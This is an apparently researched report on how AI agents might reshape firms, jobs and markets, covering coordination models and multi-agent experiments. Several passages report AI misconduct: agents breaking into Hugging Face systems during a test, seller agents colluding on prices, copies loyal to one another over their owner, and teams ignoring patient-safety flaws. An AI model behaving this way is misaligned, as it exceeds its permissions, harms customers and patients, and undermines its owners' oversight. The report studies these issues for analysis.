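| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | One giant AI firm | Human teams of 6 or 7, and a mixed firm of about 9 |
| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | One giant AI firm | Two human teams of 6, and a little AI production |

The next table gives jobs and pay for the same cases. Specialists are the coders and writers.

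| AI | Specialists employed, of 12 | Coordinators employed, of 2 | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 12 | 2 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | 12 | About 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Superintelligent | 12 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Minimal AGI is as good as the average person working alone. Human teams remain far more competent, so everyone keeps their job. But anyone can start more AI firms, and people do so until the price in the large market falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and pay falls with it. A specialist is still slightly better off, because their new pay of 2.90 buys 14.4 units of the product instead of 13.8, but a coordinator can buy only 6.4 units instead of 8.0.

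Supercompetent AI does every task better than the best human but coordinates no better than the average human. AI firms therefore still have about seven agents, even though each agent produces seven times as much as before. People who coordinate now earn more than people who specialize, because helping very productive AI copies work together adds more than doing the same tasks as them. Pay collapses at this stage, but firms stay small, so there is less upheaval than task benchmarks alone would suggest.

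With supercooperative AI, one firm takes over the large market, even though its agents are no better at coding or writing than the average person. Human teams survive in the small market, which can't absorb enough output for such a firm to benefit from its size. About one of the two coordinators is out of work because AI no longer needs help with coordination.

In this example, all twelve specialists keep their jobs even though superintelligent AI is better than every person at everything. They keep them because their pay has fallen so far that a human team is a cheap way to serve the small market. The result is fragile because specialists earn 0.27, barely more than the 0.25 they could get by not working. If not working were worth 0.30, probably none of them would work. The paper also covers only AI just above the threshold of superintelligence and leaves out what happens to jobs as AI improves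 further.

If AI coordination is below 1, the number of firms increases as the market grows, and each firm's share shrinks toward zero. If it is above 1, firms as large as the market itself produce nearly all the output in large markets. Such a firm may later run fewer agents, because as agents improve, fewer copies can satisfy all the customers. A firm's share of output is therefore a better measure of concentration than the number of agents it runs.

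### Gradual and sudden loss of jobs

In the same model, employment can decline slowly or collapse, depending on whether people and AI work in the same firms. Imas and colleagues show this by raising the value of not working to 1, which equals the cost of running a copy of the AI.

In the gradual case, a firm of about eleven specialists and AI agents serves the small market. AI coordination stays at 0.96. When AI's skill at both tasks is 3, the firm employs the equivalent of 4.6 specialists. At 3.15 it employs 2.4, and near 3.3 the last one leaves. Because the firm replaces a few people with AI copies at each step, its payroll records would show the trend long before the last specialist left.

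In the sudden case, AI's skill stays at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs at first, and shortly before employment drops they all work in human-only teams. When AI coordination reaches about 0.85, an AI firm of eleven copies can produce as cheaply as a human team. Just above that level, employment drops from twelve to zero, even though AI output per copy is only about 13% higher than it was at 0.80 and AI is still less competent than the teams it replaces.

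The model doesn't include time, so "sudden" here means that a small change in AI's abilities is enough to cause the shift. Real companies have contracts, licenses and loyal customers, so the shift could take years. Employment figures would still give little warning, but pay would give some, since specialists earn 1.14 when AI coordination is 0.80 and only 1 when they lose their jobs.

People and AI tend to share a firm if each is good at what the other does badly. They tend to separate if one coordinates much better, because mixing them holds it back. As AI coordination improves, an economy can move from the gradual case to the sudden one. A few years of slow decline would then be a poor guide to the next few.

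### Testing the model's assumptions

Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. They expect that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over. They also call their formula a little "ad hoc". The number 1.75 is a choice, and doubling it would roughly double every best size but leave the threshold at 1 unchanged.

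The model assumes that industries are competitive, which is least plausible for giant firms, where the assumption matters most. In the model, outsiders can replace any industry that serves buyers and workers worse than they could, so every firm breaks even and a giant firm passes its savings on to customers. In practice, a rival would have to start nearly as large as the giant to match its costs, and few investors would finance that. The giant could then charge more and produce less, so the economy would gain less from its efficiency than it does in the model.

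The model also has only one type of AI, which firms can copy without limit at a fixed price. In reality, the supply of chips limits the number of copies, so a growing giant would have to outbid other users for chips and would drive up the price. If there were separate AIs for coding and writing, each with the skills of the human specialist, they could together reach a competence of 5, and small firms might combine them just as well as a large firm could. The model also leaves out shared errors. If one flaw could stop all copies at once, customers would have a reason to keep several suppliers, even at a higher price.

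Coordination varies with the work and probably with the size of the group, but the model treats it as a single number. Designing an aircraft takes far more coordination than sorting a million photographs. The same agents might have a coordination above 1 in one industry and below 1 in another, so giant firms could dominate the first and never appear in the second. The model also assumes that a firm's coordination is the average of its members', so one bad coordinator among a hundred does little harm. But in real projects, a single agent that deletes the shared files can stop everyone's work.

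Imas and colleagues cite estimates for today's agent teams that range from 0.48 to 0.68. With these estimates and the example's value of 1.75, the best size would be two to four agents.

### The pull toward markets and small firms

The model includes only one of Coase's two costs. Its firms sell to consumers and never buy from one another, so it leaves out costs like the $60 that Halden pays to use an outside supplier.

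Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, concentrate on that missing cost. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them are mostly office work, which agents could do very cheaply. An agent can ask a hundred suppliers for quotes at once, or start negotiating for a summer rental house more than a year ahead. If buying becomes this easy, companies have less reason to do things themselves. In the extreme, nearly everyone would trade with everyone else, and firms as we know them would lose much of their purpose.

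However, Shahidi and colleagues give reasons why easy search may not make markets run smoothly. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that choosing among them becomes harder. Sellers can also deliberately make their prices harder to compare. The internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, though many economists expected it to because customers could compare prices in seconds.

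*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) describes the kind of firm that low transaction costs would favor. Customers state what they want through one interface, and the work passes through a thin layer of shared standards to many small specialists, who compete to do it. The firm is "headless" because no manager directs the specialists. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for such systems, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

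If every supplier's software has to work directly with every other supplier's, 10 suppliers need 45 connections and 1,000 need almost 500,000. If each supplier connects only to a shared standard, 1,000 suppliers need 1,000 connections, and adding another supplier takes about the same amount of work however many there are already.

Someone still has to check the work. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, the cost of checking a job that involves k suppliers is

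b × k^γ + d × q × k²

The first part covers checks on each supplier's own work. If companies can reuse the same tests, γ is below 1 and this cost grows slowly. The second part covers checks that the suppliers' results are consistent with one another, and q is the fraction of suppliers for which this matters. With b = d = 1, γ = 0.5 and 16 suppliers, the separate checks cost 4 units, and the consistency checks add about 2.6 if q is 0.01 or 128 if q is 0.5. Research reports and marketing texts resemble the low-q case, because a mistake in one paragraph rarely spoils the others. Settling payments between banks resembles the high-q case, because every account has to balance. Klein and Wieczorek expect such work to stay inside integrated systems.

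They acknowledge that AI also makes large firms easier to run. In a classic model by the economist Oliver Williamson, part of every instruction gets lost at each level of management. If 90% survives each level, 59% is left after five. If AI raises the share to 99%, 95% is left, and the firm can grow. They expect large firms to grow this way in industries where knowledge changes slowly, such as logistics. In law, medicine and software, they expect small specialists to outcompete large firms, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up to date over hundreds of clients.

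This part of the argument is less convincing for firms made up of copies. A giant firm can spread the same cost over thousands of its own projects, and once one agent learns the new tax rules, the firm can copy it to every department overnight. The specialist's advantage would then have to come from competition, since clients can drop a bad supplier more easily than a large company can close a bad department.

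Klein and Wieczorek expect the headless economy to have a few very large companies running the shared layer, many tiny specialists below them and little in between. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) explains why running that layer gives a company power even if the technical standards are open to all. The company whose agent takes the customer's request can decide which specialist gets the work, learn from the results and later offer the service itself. Specialists are safer from this when someone has to be accountable for the work. A client who needs a signed audit, for example, wants an accountant's name on it and a record that would stand up in court. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore advise specialist firms to keep signing the work and holding the records, even if they give up direct contact with the customer.

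### When both costs fall

Both of Coase's costs could fall. Hadfield and Koh argue that the human limits on firm size may not apply to agents. They also expect agents to make markets cheaper to use by shopping, comparing prices and doing market research.

Firms also have new reasons to grow. When an agent does a job, it generates data that the company can use to improve every copy of the agent. An agent trained for one industry may also be useful in another. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which, as it becomes cheaper for a firm to maintain different abilities, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

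We can't tell how large firms will be from the fall in both costs alone, as Halden's numbers show. The company keeps work in-house as long as coordinating it costs less than buying it.

| What agents change | Cost of buying a job | Cost of coordinating the first, second, third kind of work, and so on | Kinds of work Halden does itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 | $3, $6, $9 ... | 20 |
| Both costs fall by 90% | $6 | $0.30, $0.60, $0.90 ... | 20 |
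| Buying falls by 90%, coordinating by half | $6 | $1.50, $3, $4.50 ... | 4 |
| Buying falls by half, coordinating by 90% | $30 | $0.30, $0.60, $0.90 ... | 100 |

Someone who knows only that agents will make transactions 90% cheaper can't tell whether Halden will do 4 kinds of work, 20, or more than 20.

Which cost will fall further depends partly on which of the copies' advantages exist only within a company. Imas and colleagues list three reasons why copies may coordinate better than people: they run the same model, they can hand over their complete working state, and they pursue a common objective. Two companies can have the first advantage if they rent the same model. They will rarely want to exchange complete working states, because these contain prices, customers' names and plans. And they can't fully share an objective while they have different owners.

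This suggests that agents will lower the cost of coordinating inside firms more than the cost of trading between them, at least for work that depends on a lot of shared context. Markets may work better for work that a buyer can describe in a page and check in a minute, because context matters little there. The argument is only theoretical, and it could weaken if companies find secure ways to share information or if agents inside the same firm turn out to pursue different objectives.

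### Would copies be loyal to one another?

Several writers imagined economies of copied workers long before language models existed. The kinds of firms they described depended mainly on how loyal they expected the copies to be.

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson called all the copies of one person a clan. He expected members of a clan to trust one another more than most relatives do, since they share a personality and all their memories up to the moment of copying. But they would still work for pay, alongside members of other clans, and grow apart as their experiences differed. Their loyalty would be strong but limited, so Hanson's economy still has firms, wages and markets. The clan takes over some functions of a family or a brand. An employer who was happy with one copy knows roughly what to expect from the next.

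Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered much stronger loyalty. Groups of copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group have an advantage over groups whose members look after themselves. A copy that accepts deletion when its task is finished doesn't need savings or a pension. An owner could also test one copy thoroughly, save it and start every working day from the saved version, so that the copies never have time to diverge. Competition would then favor such groups, which Shulman calls superorganisms. In an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he extended the argument to intelligent software in general and compared these groups to social insects. He saw a risk that they would override human values, but also a chance that they would help solve global coordination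 problems.

Hanson replied in a post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, and treated the paper as another argument for an idea he had been debating, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. He and Shulman differ partly in how devoted they think copies would be to one another. A group of copies with the family feeling Hanson describes would still need contracts and incentives when large sums are involved. If copies were as self-sacrificing as Shulman describes, they would need neither, and the usual reasons for dividing an economy into separate firms would largely disappear.

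In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applied similar reasoning to companies. Google's chief executive today sees only filtered reports on about 200,000 employees. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, read every piece of code and handle every negotiation. A central version would absorb what the copies learned. The company might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one role, because a single good decision could be worth billions. Patel assumes the firm would have no internal conflicts of interest, since every manager would in effect be the same manager.

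Even so, Patel doesn't expect one firm to take over the whole economy. A company's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. A firm without competitors could pursue a mistaken plan for years while every AI copy agreed that it was going well. He also expects worse conflict between shareholders and AI managers, because the shareholders would know almost nothing about the company compared with the managers. He says he is only 25% sure that the essay is roughly right.

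None of these authors had evidence about how copies of today's models treat one another. Copies of the same model don't necessarily share an objective, because they can be given different instructions. Suppose Halden tells one copy to keep the claims department's costs down and another to do the same for the legal department. Each can succeed by passing expensive cases to the other, just as two human managers might.

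Copies may also be loyal to one another without being loyal to their owner. Agents that cooperate easily may cooperate on something nobody asked for, as several hundred did in July 2026 when they broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a security test. An owner who can't rule this out might divide the agents into groups that check one another, and limit what each group can see. That would reduce the gains from coordination and therefore a giant firm's advantage.

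### Signs of which way an economy is moving

The most direct measurement is how output changes as a team of identical agents grows while each agent keeps the same computing power. Imas and colleagues recommend adding this to the usual benchmarks, which test agents one at a time. If ten times as many agents produce four times as much, the exponent is 0.6, well below the threshold of 1.

Tests of small teams can mislead, though. In the model's example, six coders produce 8.2 times as much as one, because they gain so much from dividing the work. Someone who tested only those two sizes would conclude that bigger teams are always better. But doubling the team from six to twelve raises output only 1.92-fold, so output per coder falls. A test should therefore keep doubling the team until the gains from dividing work run out, and should be repeated for several kinds of work.

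Imas and colleagues cite studies finding that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable startups and have fewer layers of management. They take this as a sign that AI's competence has so far improved faster than its coordination. But employee counts leave out agents. A startup with 15 people and 300 agents would look small if only its employees were counted, so statisticians would need to record spending on agents as well as payroll.

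Under Coase's theory, companies' purchases are also evidence. If agents are making markets cheaper to use, companies would buy a growing share of their agents' work from other companies. If coordination inside firms is improving faster, they would cancel such contracts and run the agents themselves. Klein and Wieczorek's model provides a more detailed test. In an economy of small specialists, connecting one more supplier should cost about the same whether there are 50 or 5,000, and the coordination cost per task should stay roughly level. If that cost rises as the number of suppliers grows, they expect the work to move back into large firms.

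Concentrated chip ownership would not prove that agents work in giant firms, because one company could own most of the chips and rent them to a million small firms that do the work. To tell the difference, a forecaster has to find out who gives the agents their tasks and who sells the results.

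## Checking the projection against groups of agents that already exist

The projection assumes that large numbers of agents can work together, whether in giant firms or in open markets. Researchers have mostly tested this on groups of three to eighty agents. The results depend heavily on the kind of work, and some of the best-known results come from outdated models.

The most useful tests for a projection compare a group with a single agent that gets the same computing power. The stock of chips is fixed at any moment, so a team that uses four times as much computing to do twice as much work lowers total output. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that Claude Research, an Anthropic product, uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one. To justify the extra tokens, such a team has to accomplish 3.75 times as much or do something that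 one agent couldn't do at all. Teams can sometimes do such things because current models handle very long texts badly, so a single agent often can't make good use of that many tokens.

### Teams with a shared task

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) examines teams of agents built with popular open-source software and running on models such as GPT-4o. According to Imas and colleagues, the teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. The study sorts the failures into 14 types, which come from poor system design, misunderstandings between agents and inadequate checking of results. We can't tell from the failure rates alone how much teamwork is to blame, because a single agent might have failed many of the same tasks.

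*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison a projection needs, between single agents and four kinds of team given the same total computing budget. It covers six benchmarks and nine models, ranging from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 35% and a team with a coordinating agent scored 63%, a relative gain of 81%, because the team could research several sources at once.

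On a planning test set in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Success fell from 57% for the single agent to between 17% and 35% for the teams, a relative drop of 39% to 70%. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory they could all already see, and it used much of its budget on messages.

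Teams rarely helped once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* also covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, and it found that such a threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of validation cases. On a fixed set of tasks, teams therefore become less useful as models improve. But companies will also give better models harder tasks, and single agents still often fail at those.

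The 17.2 figure from Kim and colleagues is an estimate, based on transcripts, of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. Imas and colleagues cite it as evidence that uncoordinated teams amplify errors up to 17.2 times, but the share of tasks that failed rose only 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

Larger teams can do well when the work divides easily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and shared their findings on a forum. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. Separate agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million. Most of the team's advantage came from being free to choose where to look, since roughly half of its findings were in code that the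 separate agents had no instructions to search. Without those findings, the team found about 5 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

Mathematicians can get similar gains by dividing a proof into pieces. *Danus* (2026), a system for mathematical research, has each agent work on its own small facts, because agents that edited one shared document kept interfering with one another. Seven agents established 3,157 facts in five days, and the final theorem needed 664 of them, or 21%. Adding agents stopped helping when a proof required an idea that no single call to the model could produce.

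Agents do worse when they depend on one another's work. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of code changes merged into the shared program fell steeply as teams grew. Teams on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mostly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while working in the same files. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. In Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the coding company Cursor describes a similar result. A large group of agents built a web browser from scratch, which worked as a proof of concept but was far from polished.

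Groups can also fail to combine what their members know. In another test by Anthropic, four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

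*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) calls the cost of passing along such information a contextual transaction cost. It resembles Coase's transaction costs, except that it also arises between agents with the same owner. In Liu's simulation of 8,000 tasks, teams modeled on human committees and hierarchies often did worse than teams with a shared record of the work. The simulation illustrates the theory more than tests it, since the results depend on the costs Liu assumed.

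According to Imas and colleagues, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in September 2026 that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. On that estimate, if ten times as much reasoning by one agent raises a test score by 10 points, ten times as many agents would raise it by about 5. This suggests using long-running agents rather than large teams, though teams may still be worth the cost when a customer needs an answer quickly.

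Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the same month that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs, and that the rest came from single agents getting better at long tasks. His figure is an informal estimate, but OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) attributes OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations to a large number of agents working in concert. OpenAI's researchers also report that agents trained together easily fall into working independently. This may explain how the Navier-Stokes result fits with Brown's estimate, since many agents can contribute to a proof by exploring separate approaches with little coordination.

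### Who takes responsibility in a team

A team can complete a task and still make choices that a single agent would not. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

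With Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' software. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from a team's results on another task.

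These gaps show that the teams chose a different compromise, not that they were less competent, because software that treats fewer patients also costs less. Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers assigned to one part of the software were less likely to test the whole. When they noticed that it would miss patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Differences in testing, noticing and trying to fix such problems statistically explained 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. In the recommender task, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

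Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. In the most effective remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work, and one programmer took responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. This brought teams close to single-agent behavior in almost every case, although Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the recommender. The remedy also worked for groups of 11 or 12 Opus 4.1 agents that wrote consulting proposals. Every model in the study came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

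### One agent for each user

Many agents will work for people who have no common goal. Paliskara and colleagues studied this in 77 scenarios with up to five models, including Opus 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max. In each scenario, they compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives average results for two models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

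| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget, 4 to 16 users | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code, 4 users | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, 17 to 52 callers | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants placed group orders and booked trips. A single agent serving all the users honored a user's special request about twice as often as the teams of agents did.

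The teams failed for different reasons. With the token budget, many agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. With group orders, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it.

The remedies differed too. For the token budget, adding an agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value let teams with four or eight users outperform the single agent, but not teams with sixteen. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%. For group orders, the researchers reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. Simply trying again succeeded in 46% of them. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised that to 73%, while letting only a lead agent check out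 raised it only to 47%.

This supports the argument that agents coordinate more easily inside a firm than across firms. An owner can put one agent in charge or impose a rule on all of them, while independent users first have to agree on a leader or a platform.

### Copies that make the same choice

Agents running on the same model tend to act alike even without communicating. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. When a group of agents each had to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. This did little harm, but acting alike causes problems when agents compete for a limited resource.

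*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared agents with people choosing a route. After the same warning about congestion, the agents kept avoiding a road that had room for more of them. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. People responded to the warning in more varied ways, which may be why they spread out better.

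Developers may be able to make agents' choices more varied with a small change to their instructions. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested 24 groups of nine agents that could send jobs to either of two resources, A and B. A group could complete all eight available jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Without the change, agents chose A 160 times out of 216, which was nearly the right average, but their choices within each group varied too little. Adding a different random number to each agent's instructions barely changed the total, at 158, but made the choices within each group more mixed, and nine groups completed every job.

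### Agents that buy and sell

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for products and businesses' agents make them offers. Bansal and colleagues (2025) ran it with 100 customers and 300 businesses, using models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them suitable businesses, but results got worse as the number of options grew. Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer, and easier search does little to improve a market if agents choose this way.

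In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees and made 186 deals. Employees whose agents ran on the stronger model, Opus, got better prices on average than those whose agents ran on the smaller Haiku, and those with weaker agents generally didn't notice. Customers who can't tell they are getting worse deals have no reason to change agents, so competition may not correct the difference.

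Anthropic's Project Vend let an agent run a small office shop. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money over about a month, partly by giving discounts too easily and selling metal cubes below cost. Newer models later did better. Requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more than adding a second agent as chief executive, just as a required check helped more than putting one agent in charge of the group orders.

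These experiments started agents off with a shop or a market. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether exchange would arise without any instruction to trade. They put six identical agents, running on either GPT or DeepSeek models, in a simulated world for 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day and dropped out when its energy reached zero. It could gain 14 to 34 units by solving a task, but there were only three tasks a day.

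In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers, totaling about 14% of the energy they earned. They also made loans and promised one another access to tasks. Many transfers went to agents that didn't have enough energy to cover the next day's charge, and nearly all of those kept the recipient from running out. Two of the worlds had no transfers. The researchers ran only one world without tasks, and its agents made no transfers either, although they could talk, vote and send energy. When the researchers removed the consequences of running out of energy, transfers across four matched worlds fell from 41 to 1, but agents kept competing for tasks.

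Agents can start exchanging resources without being told to if the resources matter to them. But six copies that sometimes keep one another running are closer to a household than to a market with thousands of sellers. In Anthropic's pricing tests, groups of three to eight sellers colluded almost immediately, so exchange between agents does not guarantee competition.

### What Moltbook teaches about counting

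Moltbook, an online forum on which only AI agents post, opened in late January 2026. It soon had more than 770,000 registered agents, but only 90,704 were active during the first three weeks that researchers analyzed, as Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, reports. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) gives counts from a larger set of data:

| What is counted | Number | Share of registered accounts |
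|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 1.5 million | 100% |
| Agents that posted or commented | 184,909 | 12% |
| Agents active in the busiest week | 124,000 | 8% |
| Agents active in a week after the decline | Under 12,400 | Under 1% |
| People operating the accounts | 17,000 | 1% |

The active share was about 12% in both datasets. The number of operators comes from the security company Wiz and implies an average of 88 accounts per person.

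Even the active agents did little work. Together they wrote 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, or about 129 items each. If each item took one minute of running time, they took 397,000 hours in total, or one 40-hour week for 9,900 people. Counting the 1.5 million accounts as 1.5 million digital workers would overstate the workforce by a factor of more than 150, even if all this activity had taken place in one week.

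Moltbook's 12% is a poor estimate of the share of a business's agents that would be working. Registering a forum account costs almost nothing, whereas a company that pays for agents has a reason to use them or shut them down. Moltbook is another reason to count agent hours rather than accounts, and to ask how many owners the accounts have.

Most activity on Moltbook also involved little cooperation. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a study by Yee and Sharma in which agents succeeded at only 6.7% of cooperative tasks. *MoltNet* (2026) summarizes research finding that humans started many of the forum's most widely shared events. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the interaction may only superficially imitate human conversation, with few sustained exchanges. Moltbook is therefore a weak test of a large agent economy, even though it had many agents.

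### What carries over to millions of better agents

Poor teamwork limits what agents add to the economy, but their owner can still have them work separately. Suppose a company divides its computing equally among financial analysis, office tasks and planning, and each produces the same value when single agents do it. Suppose also that coordinated teams have the effects Kim and colleagues measured, raising output by 81% in financial analysis but lowering it by 1% in office tasks and 50% in planning. Using teams for everything would raise total output by 10%, compared with 27% if the company used them only for financial analysis. A growth estimate based on separate agents is therefore a reasonable starting point for work that agents can do alone.

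It is less reliable for large projects with many connected parts, where the difficulties come partly from the work itself. Some steps have to wait for others, facts start out in different places, and agents need to know who is responsible for the whole. More capable models will still face these conditions. Copies of the same model will probably also keep making similar choices, although in a real economy they would have different instructions and memories, and some agents would run on competitors' models.

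These failure rates are unlikely to last. Mythos 5 groups combined their private facts far better than groups on other Claude models. In another test, Anthropic gave three agents incompatible goals in a shared system. Almost all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. But the large gap between Mythos Preview teams and single agents on the sepsis task showed that improvement isn't automatic. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also showed that a group can be unsafe even if it coordinates poorly on assigned work.

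The jump in scale is the hardest part to judge. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no existing system is a true society of agents. Under its definition, a society needs a large population of agents that have their own goals, share common rules, act with real autonomy and keep influencing one another. Agents on a software team have no separate goals, and a negotiation between two or three agents is too small. Rules that work for a few agents may also fail among many. Turn-taking, for example, could break down if thousands of agents flood a channel to get in first.

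Having more agents could also help. Human markets rely on reputation, courts and repeated dealings, which most of these experiments left out. A dishonest seller has little to lose in a two-hour test but might lose every customer in a lasting market. So neither the failures of small groups nor the success of 45 agents looking for software flaws proves whether a large agent economy would work or whether 45,000 agents could design an aircraft.

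A forecaster can still allow for the extra computing that teams use. Suppose the world's chips could run 100 million single-agent jobs at once. If 40% of jobs go to teams that use 3.75 times as many tokens, the average job needs 0.6 + 0.4 × 3.75 = 2.1 times as much computing, and the chips can run only about 48 million jobs at once. The number of running sessions might not fall, because each team uses several. A projection that counts every session as a separate worker would then overstate the work in progress by a factor of about two.

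## Choosing how compute and tasks are divided among agents

Whether agents work alone or in teams, someone has to decide which jobs get the chips and which agent does each job. A projection that assumes every agent-hour goes to the best available job will be too high if urgent work waits while trivial work runs. Owners can assign chips and jobs directly, let agents bid for jobs, charge for computing time, or combine these methods.

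### Orders, bids and prices

Suppose Halden Marine, the invented ship insurer, can run 300 agents, and a storm brings in 2,000 claims. A central planner, either a person or an AI, could rank the claims and assign them to agents. Central planning works well when jobs depend on one another, because the planner can make sure the surveyor's report is ready before another agent estimates the repair. It also spares the agents from negotiating. But the planner needs up-to-date information on what each job requires and what each agent can do. In the token-budget tests described earlier, a directing agent was enough for small teams but not for the largest ones.

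Bidding for tasks leaves more of the decision to those who know the details. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, gave a procedure for networks of computers:

1. A computer with a task announces it, stating who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. The computer that announced the task awards the contract to the most suitable bidder.
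4. The winner can split the task and announce the parts in the same way.

Smith simulated a network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. The computers that analyzed the signals needed several types of sensors spread over their whole area, and each sensor was best matched with the nearest computer. The procedure took account of both considerations by having sensors bid to the nearest computer and letting the computers choose among the bids.

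The sensors' bids listed their positions and equipment, but not prices. That information is enough when all the agents share a goal, but a contractor working for another company has a reason to exaggerate its abilities. The bids also don't show which of two announced tasks is more urgent. Smith thought a single priority number would not solve this in general, because computers may rate the same task differently and a task may be important in more than one way.

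A price is also a single number, but bidders have to pay it, which discourages them from calling everything urgent. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) proposed auctioning each short slice of a processor's time to the program that bids most. Less urgent programs would wait for quiet hours, when time is cheap. If the average price stayed above the cost of adding a processor, owners would add more processors.

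In a simple version of this auction, a program whose bid is too low never runs, so it can never raise its bid. Drexler and Miller compared this to trying to "auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". Their remedy was a bid that rises automatically while the program waits. If a bid starts at 10 cents and rises by 2 cents a minute, and the going price stays at 30 cents, the program runs after ten minutes.

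Miller and Drexler described the wider idea in *Markets and Computation* (1988) and called such systems agoric, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Each program pays for the machines it uses and passes the cost on to the program it serves, until the bill reaches a human user. A wasteful program therefore raises a user's bill even if the user doesn't know the program exists.

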